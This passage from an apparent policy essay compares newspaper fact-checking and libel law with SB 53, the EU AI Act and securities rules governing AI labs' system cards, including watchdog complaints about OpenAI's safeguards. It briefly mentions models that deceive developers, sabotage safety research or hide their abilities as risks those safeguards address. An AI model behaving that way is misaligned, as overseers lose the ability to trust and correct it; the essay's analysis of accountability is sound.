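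Newspapers also print things that outsiders can't check, such as private conversations and remarks by unnamed sources. Careful newsrooms check this material more thoroughly before publication, because readers won't be able to catch the mistakes afterwards. A system card for an unreleased model is like a newspaper written entirely from unnamed sources. Publications that have largely stopped checking online stories in advance can at least hope that readers or rivals will point out the errors, but a lab that did the same would leave many of its errors undiscovered. This difference makes checking before publication more important for labs than for newspapers.

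### Libel law protects reputations

An American news organisation that publishes a damaging falsehood about someone may have to pay for it. In November 2016 a federal jury found *Rolling Stone*, its parent company and Sabrina Rubin Erdely liable for defaming Nicole Eramo, a University of Virginia dean whom the article had portrayed as indifferent to Jackie's allegations. The jury awarded her $3 million. It also held the magazine responsible for republishing the article, because it had kept it online with an editor's note about its doubts. In April 2023 Fox agreed to pay Dominion $787.5 million, after a judge ruled that the statements about the company were false.

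Libel cases brought by public figures are hard to win. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, a public official who sues for libel has had to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, not just that the publisher was careless. The court later extended this rule to public figures.

The threat of a lawsuit still encourages newsrooms to check facts, as it did at *The New Yorker* in 1927. The law can also reward corrections. In California, someone who sues a newspaper can usually recover only specific financial losses unless they asked for a correction and the newspaper failed to publish one within three weeks.

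Libel law protects reputations. If a lab falsely assures the public that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, it hasn't damaged anybody's reputation, and the people it has put at risk don't know they are at risk. A different kind of law has to deal with such a claim.

### What California's SB 53 forbids

California passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI legislation, has the full text. SB 53 requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They can do this in a system card.

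The law also bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, how the developer manages that risk, or whether a large developer has carried out and complied with its own framework. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances", so a sincere but careless statement could still break the law. On paper, this is stricter than the libel rule that protects newspapers when they write carelessly about public figures.

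But the ban covers much less than a newspaper's corrections policy would. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A false claim about a model's popularity or about how often it gives bad medical advice to individuals would probably fall outside the ban. A forecast that catastrophic risk "is low" is covered, but the attorney general would have trouble proving such a vague claim false. Statements about compliance are easier to challenge because a court can compare them with the framework and the company's records.

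The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For even the smallest company in the "large developer" category, this is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer would have to commit 788 violations at the maximum penalty to owe more than Fox paid Dominion. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, records that the bill originally set the maximum at $10 million and required independent audits from 2030. Lawmakers dropped the audits, cut the penalty and added the good-faith exception to address opponents' concerns.

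They also narrowed the rules on reporting incidents, mostly to events that cause actual harm. As a result, according to KQED, the law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's leaders have since called for a stronger law.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the libel rule that rewards prompt corrections, so a lab's lawyers might worry that a frank correction would give the attorney general evidence. But staying silent is also risky, because once staff know a statement is wrong, it would be hard to argue that repeating it is reasonable. A court might take a similar view of leaving it online, as the *Rolling Stone* jury did.

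### The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI

The first public test of these rules came within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. It was the first model that the company rated High for cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place, and accused it of breaking SB 53.

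OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company had written in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card that the safeguards were necessary only if High cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

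Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

The watchdog's last argument is the strongest. OpenAI may be right about what it intended the framework to mean, but a company that explains a safety rule in the same document where it reports its compliance can choose the explanation that suits the result. SB 53 requires a developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, so whether OpenAI clarified its rule or changed it is a legal question as well as an editorial one. A checker who compared the draft card with the framework could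 have raised the problem before release.

(*Fortune*, which published Nolan's article, had to make changes of its own. It rewrote the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, moved the company's denial higher up, and told readers so in a note at the end.)

The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards.

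The Midas Project made a second accusation in September, based on a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI had published in May to explain how it meets the California law and European rules. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised in the framework to place each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53 and that the older Preparedness Framework, which it had used for these models, was still the foundation of its approach.

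This accusation is easier to check than the February one, because anyone can search the cards for the tiers. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its own framework, and if it assigned them, SB 53 would seem to require a summary of the results. OpenAI could argue that its assessments under the older framework serve the same purpose, but the Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control.

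Neither complaint appears to have led to a penalty. When Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, he accused it of misleading the public with assurances that it tested its models in secure environments under close monitoring. The title page of his complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified.

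Bonta may have chosen the older law for a practical reason. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements on any subject, so he would not have to show that the statements concerned catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is only $2,500 per violation, but California courts have counted violations by the number of people a company misled, so the total could far exceed $1 million. Private groups are also trying to use this law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other advocacy groups joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. It seeks a court order instead of money.

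### European and securities law

The European Union relies more on a regulator that can inspect the evidence. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it, and normally have outside evaluators test the model. They must publish a summary only if this is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

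The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model to run its own tests. If a developer intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the Commission can impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to fine developers of general-purpose models dates only from August 2026, so there is little experience of how the Commission will use it.

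The Commission's access partly solves the problem that outsiders can't rerun a lab's tests. But the penalty for misleading information applies to what a developer tells the Commission, so a developer could submit a careful report and still publish a system card with an exaggerated sentence.

Securities law covers public statements that matter to investors. American anti-fraud rules already applied to sales of shares in private companies, but Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave it many more shareholders who could sue. Under Rule 10b-5, a company may not make an untrue statement of a material fact, or leave out a fact that readers need to avoid being misled. Courts have applied this to press releases as well as official filings, so it could cover a system card if investors would reasonably rely on it. Shareholders have to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly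 and that the falsehood cost them money. But a company can be liable for even an honest mistake in the registration statement it files before selling its shares to the public.

These rules can apply to some of the judgements that are hardest to challenge under SB 53. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a registration statement, the Supreme Court held that a company's sincere opinion can mislead investors if it omits facts about the opinion's basis that contradict what a reasonable reader would assume. Saying "we believe the risk is low" could therefore mislead investors if the company's own specialists had told it the opposite. Anthropic left a similar kind of doubt out of its public risk report in August. However, it published that report before its shares were listed, and in its filing for the listing it was more open about how close it was to the factor-of-two threshold.

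Securities law also protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings, though not those made in an initial public offering. Lawyers may therefore add pages of general cautions to system cards, which would reduce the lab's legal risk but make the cards less useful. Shareholders can recover only what they lost on their shares. If a lab's false assurance never affected the share price, shareholders would have no claim under Rule 10b-5, however much the model harmed other people.
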